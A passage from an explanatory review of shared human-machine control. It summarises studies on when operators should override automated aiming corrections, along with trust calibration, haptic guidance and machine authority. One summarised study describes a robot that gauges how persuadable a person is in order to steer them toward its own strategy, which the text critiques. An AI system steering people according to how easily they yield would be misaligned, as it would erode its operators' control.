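Accuracy also varies with conditions. If the machine picks the right target only 60 percent of the time in fog, and the operator still picks it 80 percent of the time, they disagree on 44 of every 100 shots, and the machine is right on 12 of those 44, about 27 percent. The operator should usually override it in fog, even if its average accuracy in all weather is 90 percent.

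The operator and the machine may also make the same errors, for example when glare misleads both eye and camera. If their overall accuracies stay at 80 and 90 percent but both are wrong on 8 shots in 100 instead of 2, they disagree on only 14 shots, and the machine is right on 12 of those, about 86 percent. The operator who scored 92 percent by choosing case by case would now score 89, slightly worse than always yielding. Shared errors of this kind strengthen the case for yielding when the two disagree, but they also make agreement less reassuring, because the operator and the machine now choose the same wrong target four times as often.

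The argument also leaves out what the operator knows about the particular case. The figure of 69 percent is right for someone who knows only that the two disagree. Suppose the operator then notices something the sensors can't detect, and that clues like this turn up three times as often when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the machine is right fall from 18:8 to 6:8, or about 43 percent. The clue has to be new, because an expert who merely feels sure may be counting the evidence behind their original choice twice.

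Even when the machine is probably right, one of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. Suppose the machine would fire, the operator would hold, and the machine has a 69 percent chance of being right. Holding is still the better choice if a wrong shot is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed opportunity.

Overriding a machine also takes effort, which Banik and Hovakimyan include in their model of control passing between a human and a machine. In the model, trying to take over is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the effort of the attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time, human control has to bring a benefit of more than two units. In their simulation of a drone holding its altitude, switching selectively performed better on the model's measure than leaving either the human or the machine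 in charge throughout. The simulation doesn't show that real operators would switch at the right moments.

### Controllers and their own solutions

Air traffic control provides some of the best evidence on how skilled people respond to a machine's judgement. Controllers routinely face problems with several workable answers, although their work doesn't involve aiming. Westin, working with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, used the term strategic conformance for the match between a machine's apparent way of solving a problem and the operator's own.

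In their main experiment, which Westin describes in the thesis, 16 professional controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. Three were trainees near the end of their training. About three weeks later, they resolved the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points so that the controllers wouldn't recognise the conflicts. Half of the suggestions were actually replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and half were replays of a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

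Participants accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9, and afterwards reported that they had not recognised the replays.

The controllers still rejected a quarter of their own solutions, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the machine's approach differs from the operator's. They rejected about 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions. If 25 percent is the normal rejection rate for advice that matches their own past behaviour, the difference in approach explains only about 18 of those 43 percentage points. The other 25 could come from a dislike of automated advice, or from controllers solving the same problem differently at different times.

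Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tried to find out which factors affect whether controllers accept automation, using 14 Swedish air traffic controllers and trainees. Individual variation looked like a plausible factor. Ten of the 14 solved the test conflict the same way all four times, but only if the researchers could choose among four definitions of "the same way".

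The evidence for a dislike of automation was weaker. In one part of the study, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the label could have made little difference to acceptance. But in a questionnaire they rated the solutions labelled as human as somewhat safer and more like their own. Two respondents also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

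In another part of the study, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as the Shannon result, but a gap of two suggestions could easily be due to chance.

Busy traffic also raised acceptance at Shannon, from 57.0 percent in quiet scenarios to 74.6 percent in busy ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice. If so, they accepted some of it because they lacked time to object. This is a concern for aiming, where the operator often has far less than 15 seconds.

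A larger study by Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, had more complicated results. It involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, who averaged well over 15 years of experience. The advice followed the controller's own style, the group's typical style, or an algorithm's calculation of the best solution, which ignored the controllers' preferences. Controllers could accept a suggestion unchanged, adjust the heading slightly, or make a larger change.

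Controllers did not consistently favour advice in their own style over the algorithm's solution. In one Italian scenario they agreed more with the algorithm's solution, but in one Swedish scenario it received the lowest ratings. One reason may be that the researchers had only six examples from which to work out each controller's style. Another may be the algorithm's target distance between aircraft, which was roughly 7 nautical miles in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden. Controllers who preferred a distance close to that target generally responded better to the algorithm's solutions.

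The researchers had expected explanations to increase acceptance, but found no overall benefit. The explanations showed the advice's target distance, so controllers could see when it differed from their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers who preferred a distance close to the algorithm's typically left it unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation may have helped the controllers who changed the distance to disagree for a clear reason.

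Experience may make people less willing to accept a different approach. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes work by Guleria and colleagues with two controllers. The more experienced controller, who was very consistent, accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to their own. The less experienced one sometimes adopted the other's solution because it seemed more efficient. With only two people, this is little more than an anecdote, and Guleria and colleagues treat it as a question for further research.

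None of these experiments shows whether controllers override in the right cases. At Shannon, every suggestion was workable, so a controller who rejected one was not catching an error. People in these experiments accepted advice more readily when it resembled what they would have done, which is a poor guide to whether the advice is right. An operator who accepted the machine's choice only when it matched their own would gain nothing from the machine, and in the two-target example would still score 80 percent. If they yielded in 56.6 percent of disagreements, the rate at which the Shannon controllers accepted their colleagues' solutions, and did so regardless of who was right, they would score about 86 percent. Westin also raises the ethical concern that designers could use conformance to win acceptance for a system regardless of how well it performs.

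### Algorithm aversion and expert discounting

Psychologists have studied the same reluctance in forecasting, where it is easier to check who was right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it outperforms people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people predict students' scores on a standardised test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions and chose in advance whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

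In a second experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two points as when they could adjust them by ten. They seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had. This suggests that letting operators adjust the aim point slightly might make them more willing to use an automated aiming correction. However, two points of adjustment can't fix a forecast that is badly wrong, and a small adjustment to the aim point would not help an operator whose machine had locked on to the wrong target.

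People sometimes accept advice more readily from an algorithm than from other people. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise it. They measured the weight on advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves. It resembles α in the blending rule, except that the person sets it. In one experiment, people guessed from a photograph how heavy someone was. Their average weight on advice was 0.45 when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and saw advice of 170 would move to 159 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 156 if they thought it came from other people.

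Professionals in US national security, who make forecasts as part of their work, gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. This is the clearest case here of skilled people overriding advice too much. But the result may not carry over to aiming, because a forecaster has time to reconsider an estimate, and a marksman in a changing wind may have better private information than a forecaster does.

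Westin and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that people often trust automation more than a human adviser at first, but are less forgiving of its errors. After seeing one bad correction, an operator might override several good ones.

### Wrong guesses and insistent robots

Unlike advice, which a forecaster can ignore, a machine that shares the controls keeps pushing toward its own goal. According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, a paper on robots that learn from their users, the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's robot-arm study liked strong help on hard tasks when the robot had predicted the right object, and weak help when it had predicted the wrong one. On easy tasks, some welcomed the small gain in efficiency, while others wanted to stay in control of the robot.

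These preferences are sensible, but they don't settle how strong the help should be, because nobody knows in advance which guesses will be wrong. A designer could make the help depend on whether the two agree. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested this with 14 people who used a gamepad to control a robot arm while a pretrained program issued its own commands. Their rule sets the machine's weight at each moment from the angle θ between the two commands:

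α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The machine's weight is about 0.998 when both commands point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. When they point in opposite directions, it is about 0.002, so the person has almost complete control.

In simulation, people working alone completed 44 percent of the tasks. Adding the program at a fixed weight of 0.5 left that rate unchanged, while the agreement rule raised it to 75 percent. One task required sustained movement in the opposite direction to the program's, and at half weight, equal and opposite commands cancel out, so the arm doesn't move. On a real arm, the fixed weight achieved 64.3 percent success, against 34.5 percent for people alone, so a fixed weight isn't always a bad choice.

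The agreement rule favours the person whenever the person and the program disagree. This made sense for a program that completed only 8.3 percent of the simulated tasks by itself, but it would lose much of the benefit of a machine that is right in 69 percent of disagreements. The rule also can't distinguish a slip from a judgement. If a hand jerks in the wrong direction, the rule gives the jerk nearly full weight, although an aiming correction ought to remove such movements.

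*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that tries to guide a person toward the strategy it rates as more effective, sometimes against the person's preference. The robot estimates how willing the person is to adapt. It keeps steering an adaptable person toward that strategy, but gives way to someone unwilling to adapt in order to keep their trust. In an experiment with human participants, teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the person's preference, while trust remained high.

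This robot decides when to insist based on how persuadable the person is, so it could overrule a good judgement from an expert who gives way easily and accept a bad one from a stubborn novice. The method therefore depends on the robot's strategy usually being the better one, which is the first claim in the argument for yielding. The robot also has to insist and observe the response to learn whether someone will adapt, and a single shot is too short for that.

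### Conflicting views from a drone

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied a disagreement about whether to act. In the experiment, 33 people supervised a simulated driverless ground vehicle, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. At a narrow passage, the vehicle stopped and prompted the participant to let it continue or take over. Its own camera showed a clear path. In half of the cases the researchers analysed, the drone's earlier picture also showed a clear path, and in the other half it showed a truck or fallen logs in the way.

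Participants took over in 31.8 percent of the cases where the drone's view conflicted with the vehicle's camera, and in 7.6 percent of the others. Letting the vehicle continue in the remaining conflicts was reasonable, because its camera showed the current scene and the drone's picture was older. Participants' average rating of the system's reliability fell from 6.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale when the views conflicted. Even so, only three said they would rather not have had the drone's view. Many valued it for planning ahead, even if they didn't base their decisions on it.

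Conflicting pictures did not significantly lengthen decisions, which took about 3.6 seconds on average. However, the researchers started timing only when the vehicle asked for a decision. Because of a production error, three of the four kinds of video showed the drone's earlier picture again 4 to 7 seconds before that request. Participants could have done much of their thinking before timing began, so the result doesn't show that people resolve such conflicts quickly.

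The participants were also choosing between two machine sources, and had not formed a plan that either source overruled. Taking over had no downside for them, since each scenario ended as soon as they chose and nobody had to drive. In the cases analysed, the path was always clear, so every takeover was unnecessary. The experiment would have been more informative if the drone had sometimes detected a real obstacle that the vehicle missed, because the researchers could then have checked whether people took over in the right cases.

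## Trusting, accepting and using a correction

In the drone experiment, participants' trust in the system dropped when its two views conflicted, but nearly all of them still accepted having the drone's view. Use can differ from both trust and acceptance. Operators may leave a correction switched off even though they trust it, or use one they distrust because they have too much else to do. They may also aim at the wrong place by following a correction they like.

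### Stated trust and actual use among army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether operators' stated trust in automation predicts how much they use it. They studied 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, at the Army's aeromedical research laboratory. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and dealing with communications. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked ("delegation"). A prompt also offered the automation when performance on a task fell below a set level, and switching it on then counted as "compliance". "Reliance" was the time the automation stayed on.

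Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in this automation. Those who were more willing to trust automation in general tended to trust this automation more, but neither score predicted reliance, delegation or compliance. The researchers set the automation's accuracy to 70 percent in two trials and 90 percent in the other two, but this made no detectable difference to its use.

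The type of task mattered much more. Seventeen aviators did four trials each, so each task could be delegated 68 times. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Each aviator gave one trust rating per trial for all the automation, so the rating can't explain why the same person handed over tracking but kept communications. Some aviators presumably trusted the automation to do a task but still did it themselves. This is an inference, because the published results don't match individual trust scores to individual choices.

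Workload was the main influence on compliance. Aviators' workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Trust again had no detectable effect on whether they followed one. The Shannon air traffic controllers also accepted more suggestions when traffic was heavy. A designer who counts how often operators leave a correction on may therefore be measuring how busy they are.

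With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Still, it suggests that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what operators do. Leaving the automation off also seems to have lowered task scores, since each additional 10 percent of time with it on was associated with about one more point. The automation did not make the work feel lighter.

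Delegating to the automation and complying with a prompt to switch it on were both associated with longer use, but the link was stronger for delegation (coefficient 0.309) than for compliance (0.193). Ranes and colleagues interpret this to mean that operators stay with automation longer when they have chosen it themselves. A simpler explanation is that an aviator can delegate at the start of a trial, while a prompt appears only after performance has slipped, when less of the trial remains. Ranes and colleagues also don't directly test the difference between the coefficients. That difference is 0.116, with a standard error of about 0.066 if the two estimates are treated as independent, which is slightly short of the usual threshold for significance.

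The participants were skilled aviators, and tracking a target is similar to aiming. But the automation took over a task when the aviator switched it on, and the study did not record whether any of them disagreed with where it pointed.

### Calibration

Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine actually is. Operators who trust a machine too much stop checking it, and those who trust it too little waste effort checking it or do the work themselves. Calibration has to hold from one situation to the next, which an average can't show. Suppose a sight picks the right target 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and operators take half of their shots in each. Three operators say how often they expect it to be right:

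| Operator | In clear weather | In fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 75% |

All three averages equal the sight's true average, but only A is calibrated. B tends to overrule the sight too often in clear weather and too seldom in fog, and C has the two conditions backwards. Averaging across people also hides miscalibration, because one operator who trusts everything and another who trusts nothing can average out to a sensible-looking score.

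In the earlier two-target example, the machine was right 90 percent of the time overall but only 69 percent of the time when it disagreed with the operator. An operator whose trust matched the overall figure would therefore overestimate the machine's accuracy when deciding whether to override it.

Most trust questionnaires can't detect miscalibration directly, since nobody can say whether five out of seven is too much trust in a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. Researchers can instead check whether trust, or use, changes when reliability does. By that test the aviators look badly calibrated, because they used the 70 percent automation as much as the 90 percent version. They may not have had time to notice the difference in five-minute trials, or, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, they may have considered both good enough. If even the 70 percent version did better than an aviator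 could while handling four tasks, using both equally was sensible.

### Measuring reliance from where the hand lands

Gibo, Mugge and Abbink (2017), in *Trust in haptic assistance*, measured reliance without asking participants about it. Ten people held the handle of a robotic device and made quick 25-centimetre reaches toward a target hidden somewhere along a curved wall. Six dots appeared around the target, and their centre was the best visual guess at its position. As the hand moved, the device pushed it toward a straight path that missed the target by a random amount on each reach, typically about a centimetre. The force never exceeded 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, so people could push through it. The researchers had warned them that the guidance might not always be correct, and the screen showed the target's true position after each reach.

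The dots and the force usually indicated slightly different places, so the hand's final position showed how much the person had relied on each. Suppose the centre of the dots is 2 cm to the right of the point the force guides the hand towards. Measured from that point, someone who ignores the force lands at 2 cm and someone who ignores the dots lands at 0. Someone who lands at 0.5 cm has given the dots a weight of 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 and the force the remaining 0.75. A single reach is too noisy to give a reliable weight, so Gibo and colleagues fitted a line through each person's last 100 reaches in each condition and took its slope as the weight on the dots.

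These weights can be compared with the ones that would give the most accurate aim. If the two sources err independently, the best weight for each is proportional to one divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose the dots are typically off by 1 cm and the force by 2 cm:

- The dots score 1 ÷ 1² = 1, and the force scores 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25.
- The total is 1.25, so the dots get a weight of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 and the force gets 0.2.
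- The combined aim is typically off by 1 ÷ √1.25, or about 0.89 cm, which is slightly better than using the dots alone.

A source much worse than a person's own eyes still deserves some weight, as long as its errors are independent of the person's.

The dots were tightly grouped in one condition and widely scattered in the other. The researchers estimated how far off people would be with each source alone, partly from separate tests on a second day. In the table below, the best weights come from putting the group's average errors into the formula, and the actual weights are averages over the ten people.

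| Dots | Typical error, dots alone | Typical error, force alone | Best weight on force | Actual weight on force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly grouped | 0.79 cm | 1.4 cm | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Widely scattered | 2.8 cm | 1.4 cm | 0.80 | 0.86 |

People correctly relied on the force much more when the dots were scattered. But when the dots were tightly grouped, giving them a good view of the target, they gave the force about twice the ideal weight. The ideal weights would have reduced the typical error from 0.79 cm to about 0.69 cm. By the same formula, the weights people used would give an error of about 0.83 cm, so over-reliance would have cancelled the benefit of the force. In the experiment, people with tightly grouped dots were not detectably more accurate with the force than without it.

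People again varied widely around the average. With the tightly grouped dots, one person gave the force a weight of 0.21, close to ideal, and another gave it 0.75.

Participants may have over-relied on the force because the dots visibly disagreed with one another, while the force led to a single place and seemed certain. Many aiming aids similarly give a single answer, such as one crisp mark in a sight, without showing how wrong it might be. The over-reliance may also be smaller than it looks. Seeing the dots could have made the force easier to follow, in which case it deserved more weight than the formula gives it. The force did not simply drag people's hands along, since it shifted their final position by only about a tenth of a centimetre when two of the participants repeated the task with the target visible.

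Some participants said the force made aiming easier, even though it was often wrong, because they could lean against it. Of the cases here, this comes closest to help that people liked and wrongly followed. A correction can steady the hand while leading it to the wrong point, and the operator may notice only the steadiness.

In *Reliance on haptic assistance reflected in haptic cue weighting*, Gibo, Plaisier and colleagues (2018) varied how erratic the assisting force was. As its errors became more variable, people aimed closer to the visual cue. They did so whether or not they had been told about the errors, but those who had been told adapted faster. This is better evidence of calibration than a trust score because it shows that people adjusted their behaviour to the machine's actual errors.

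Both experiments involved real aiming and disagreement about the aim point, but the participants were not skilled operators, and the disagreements in the first experiment were mostly small. Participants in that experiment saw the dots for more than a second, on average, before they moved and felt the force, so they may already have chosen an aim point. But any such choice was based on only six dots, and a marksman with a firm view of the wind might yield much less to a correction.

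### Felt control and acceptability in opposite directions

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) examined whether a system's reliability affects both how much control people feel and how acceptable they find the system. The analysis covered 34 people who watched a cloud of dots drifting left or right and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In half of the trials, the computer chose the arrow and the participant had to press it. The computer's accuracy was low, medium or high, and in half of the trials it displayed its confidence in each direction. A beep followed each press, and participants estimated the delay between the two. After each block, they rated how useful and satisfying the system was.

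People perceived the delay as 159 ms shorter than it was with the least accurate system, and 127 ms shorter with the most accurate. This shortening, called intentional binding, is usually interpreted as a sense of control, so by that measure people felt more in control with the least accurate system. But they found that system less acceptable. Its average usefulness rating was 45, compared with 55 for the middle system and 67 for the most accurate.

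Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the task when the system is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. If so, binding in this task measures something other than whether people felt in charge of the choice. In support of this, binding was at least as strong when the computer imposed the arrow (151 ms) as when people chose it themselves (137 ms). The researchers left out direct ratings of control in case giving them influenced the acceptability ratings. The experiment therefore separates acceptability from one indirect measure of control, but participants might not have said they felt more in control with the system they disliked.

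Displaying the system's confidence raised usefulness ratings from 54 to 59, even though accuracy was the same with and without the display. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) reported an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which this kind of display was associated with a stronger sense of agency and greater acceptability. The two can evidently rise together when people learn more about what the machine is doing, but diverge when the machine only becomes less accurate.

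### Giving up control and trusting more

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people guide a robot arm along a moving path while tapping a rhythm with the other hand. The system blended the robot's command with the person's, and the analysis compared a robot weight (α) of 0.2 with one of 0.8. At the higher weight, the average tracking error fell from 2.16 cm to 0.83 cm. People also trusted the robot more, despite having much less influence over it. They rated the task as less mentally demanding, but their tapping and pupils, two indirect measures of mental load, showed no clear change.

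The robot followed the path very accurately, so giving it more control always improved the results. The researchers acknowledge that the trust ratings may partly reflect comfort with good performance. Trust was higher where tracking error was lower (a correlation of −0.56), but this figure combines both levels of assistance, so it can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of autonomy. The person and the robot were also trying to follow the same line, so nobody had to accept a correction they thought was wrong.

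Luo, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Scheme for Semi-Autonomous Driving*, studied a machine that sometimes steered toward the wrong place. Students steered a simulated military vehicle at 15 miles per hour while checking images for threats, and the machine also applied force to the steering wheel. In the first experiment, the researchers imitated a faulty position sensor by making the machine follow a line one metre from the centre of the track, so drivers who wanted to stay in the centre had to steer against its force.

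Although 24 people took part, the first 12 only provided data for estimating mental workload from eye movements. The other 12 compared fixed help with an adaptive version. The adaptive version generally eased off when the driver turned the wheel firmly, unless the driver seemed overloaded, and it pushed harder when the driver looked away from the road. Its effects were largest on steering force, as these averages show:

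| Measure | Fixed, urgent images | Adaptive, urgent images | Fixed, slower images | Adaptive, slower images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 3.63 | 4.04 | 3.29 | 3.92 |
| Distance from centre | 0.36 m | 0.28 m | 0.26 m | 0.21 m |
| Driver's steering force (torque) | 0.73 Nm | 0.36 Nm | 0.79 Nm | 0.30 Nm |

Luo and colleagues suggest that drivers applied less force partly because they trusted the adaptive help more and yielded to it. Some of the drop comes from the design itself, since it takes less force to resist a machine that backs off. The second experiment used the same platform as the first, and if the one-metre offset was still in place, drivers with fixed help were resisting a wrong correction most of the time. That would also explain their lower trust.

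The workload estimate was fairly crude, scoring 0.66 where random guessing between the two workload levels would score about 0.5. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the simpler rule of easing off when the driver steers firmly. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test that rule alone.

### Whether losing control causes rejection

Many researchers assume that people reject help because it makes them feel less in control. Kille and colleagues warn that systems that improve performance but reduce perceived control risk losing users' trust and long-term acceptance. Pagliari and colleagues cite a study in which a weaker sense of agency directly reduced acceptability. This is plausible, but help that takes control away is often also wrong or hard to predict, and either could put people off by itself.

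Several results count against felt control as the main cause. Participants in the robot-tracking study trusted the robot more when they had less control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports that people felt less control over a robot arm as assistance rose. Yet people who could set the assistance with a dial chose near-full assistance in about 20 percent of trials and none in under 5 percent.

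*Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* (Boulay, Vulliez and Daney, 2026) also provides direct evidence that bad guidance damages trust. Twenty people steered a remote robot past plastic pipes to photograph plants, and the study compared three kinds of guiding force. One pulled harder the farther the robot strayed from a path, another pushed back only outside a tube around the path, and the third attracted the robot to its goal and repelled it from obstacles. In two of the six layouts, the researchers set up the guidance without accounting for the pipes. Trust was lower in those two layouts than in three of the other four, whichever kind of force people felt.

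The average guiding force was also higher in the two bad layouts, because people had to pull against the guidance to avoid the pipes. A machine could treat that force as a sign that the operator disagrees, without stopping to ask. But the sign could be wrong, since an operator may also pull hard by mistake. The result also doesn't fully rule out a loss of felt control as a factor, because people who are fighting the guidance have probably lost some of it.

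Assistance can also fail because people can't tell what it is meant to do. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), ordinary assistance failed to reduce disagreement between person and robot in some scenarios, and in one it did worse than no assistance. Guidance that conveyed the robot's intentions improved mutual understanding and trust. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested whether announcing the machine's next move could restore people's sense of control and their acceptance of the machine. An announcement makes the machine more predictable and also makes people feel more in control, so the test can't show which of the two matters.

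The best evidence that control matters in its own right comes from forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People chose a statistical model far more often when they could adjust its forecasts. Everyone was offered the same model, so differences in its quality or predictability can't explain the result. Collier and colleagues also describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied operating a robot arm manually than using its automatic mode, although the automatic mode took much less effort.

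Loss of control probably causes some rejection, particularly when people must decide beforehand whether to commit to a machine. In shared control, there is stronger evidence that operators reject help because it is wrong or hard to interpret. A judgement conflict combines the two problems, since the operator loses control just when the correction looks wrong. An operator's complaint that a sight "takes over" therefore doesn't show which problem to fix.

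An experiment could test whether being able to cancel corrections makes skilled shooters more willing to accept them. Two groups would use a sight that makes the same corrections, but only one group could cancel them. If that group rarely did so but still accepted the sight more readily, the difference would have to come from having control, because both groups would have received almost the same help.

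## Who has the last word when operator and machine disagree

When the operator's and the machine's commands conflict, the one whose command prevails has authority. A shooter who can cancel a correction therefore has authority over it. Authority is separate from the level of assistance. A sight could do 90 percent of the aiming and still stop correcting as soon as the operator presses a switch, or do 10 percent and give the operator no way to override it.

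Designers can let the operator overpower the machine at any time, as with a motorised steering wheel whose motor is weaker than the driver's arms. They can also have the machine set limits the operator can't override. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner's computers won't let the aircraft pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A sight that withholds a shot until the aim crosses the computed point similarly limits when the operator can fire. A third option is for the machine to take over briefly and then hand control back, as the F-16 fighter's computer does when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

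### Two springs on one lever

When a person and a machine hold the same lever, each behaves roughly like a spring. A spring pulls toward its resting position with a force equal to its stiffness times its distance from that position. Suppose the person holds the lever toward 10 millimetres with a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre, and the machine holds it toward 0 with a stiffness of 1. The lever settles at the position x where the two forces balance:

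3 × (10 − x) = 1 × x, so x = 7.5 mm

The person is 2.5 mm short of their target and pushes with 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 newtons. The machine is 7.5 mm from its target and pushes back with 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 newtons. The blending rule gives the same position with α = 0.25, because the machine supplies a quarter of the total stiffness.

The person can get closer to 10 mm by tensing their arm:

| Person's stiffness | Where the lever settles | Force from each side |
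|---|---|---|
| 3 N/mm | 7.5 mm | 7.5 N |
| 9 N/mm | 9.0 mm | 9.0 N |
| 19 N/mm | 9.5 mm | 9.5 N |

The force on the lever rises only slightly, but the person's effort rises much more. People stiffen an arm by tensing opposing muscles against each other, and most of that effort adds no force at the lever. Even a very stiff arm doesn't quite bring the lever to 10 mm. To hold it there with the original stiffness, the person would have to aim for about 13.3 mm and push with 10 newtons. If the machine then suddenly stopped applying force, the lever would jump to 13.3 mm.

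The machine can stiffen too. If both sides reach 9 N/mm, the lever settles halfway, at 5 mm, with each side pushing at 45 newtons. A designer who wants the operator to prevail can cap the machine's force. With a cap of 5 newtons, a person with the original stiffness of 3 N/mm would hold the lever at about 8.3 mm.

### Steering around what the machine can't see

Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested a steering wheel of this kind with a motor that a driver could easily overpower. The motor acted as a spring with a stiffness of 1.2 newton-metres per radian, and its torque was capped at 0.82 newton-metres, which it reached when the wheel was about 39 degrees from the machine's target angle.

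Eleven people drove a simulated car at 15 miles per hour along a yellow centreline, steering around cylinders 1.4 metres wide that stood on the line. The machine steered toward a point on the centreline 10 metres ahead and had no information about the cylinders, so at each one the driver disagreed with the machine, and the machine was wrong. Everyone drove with and without the machine's help in three conditions: normally, with a screen that stayed blank except for one second after each key press, when it showed the road, and while identifying which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

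| Condition | Change in path error with help | Obstacles hit without help | Obstacles hit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal view | −30% | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| One-second glimpses | −41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Tone task | −38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The increase in collisions was statistically significant in the first two conditions but not in the tone task. With a normal view, the drivers had about two collisions in total without help and nine with it.

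The figures for path error exclude the two seconds before each obstacle and the one second after it, a total of about 90 seconds in a five-minute drive. They therefore cover only the stretches where driver and machine were steering for the same line. An average over the whole drive would have combined the benefits of the help with its drawbacks.

Drivers still avoided more than 93 percent of the obstacles in every condition, so they could override the machine. The motor was capped, so a lack of strength is unlikely to explain the extra collisions. Drivers may instead have noticed some obstacles too late. In the glimpse condition, where collisions rose most, they asked to see the road 29 percent less often when they had help. Griffiths and Gillespie call the obstacle results somewhat inconclusive and suggest sensors that would switch the help off when an obstacle appears. If inattention was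 the cause, a weaker motor alone would not have prevented the collisions.

Engineers at Delft University of Technology have worked on reducing steering conflict between drivers and machines. Drivers often cut corners slightly, so a machine that holds the centre of the lane pulls against them through the bend. The Delft approach gives the machine a reference path modelled on how people drive. It also separates the steering force needed to follow that path from the force that corrects a departure from it, so that a designer can adjust the two independently.

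The lever example shows why the path matters. If the machine's target moves from 0 to 8 mm and both stiffnesses stay the same, the lever settles at 9.5 mm and each side pushes with 1.5 newtons instead of 7.5, because the two targets are closer together. This helps when the driver and machine differ in driving style. It doesn't help a driver who has to swerve around an obstacle the machine can't detect, and a machine that copies the driver's path too closely will also copy the driver's bad habits.

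A force on the controls can tell operators how the machine is moving without pulling them toward a target the machine has chosen. In a Delft master's thesis, *Evaluation of a Haptic Stick Implementation for Enhanced Attitude Control*, Den Ouden (2026) tested a stick for steering a refuelling boom, the rigid pipe that a tanker aircraft lowers to another aircraft in flight. The stick's neutral position shifted in proportion to the boom's rotation speed, so operators could feel the boom's motion. They tracked the desired position 35 to 50 percent better than with sticks that lacked this feedback, without more control effort, and every participant preferred the new stick.

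The boom's stick gave operators information through force and left all the authority with them. Den Ouden expects this to matter more as refuelling becomes automated, because operators will get less practice in manual control but will still have to step in when the automation fails. Operators' preference for the stick is encouraging for haptic guidance in general, but it doesn't show that they would welcome a stick that pulled the boom toward a place they hadn't chosen.

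### Why fighter pilots resisted an automatic pull-up

The best-documented case of skilled operators accepting a machine that overrules them comes from the F-16. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or fixate on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

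The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

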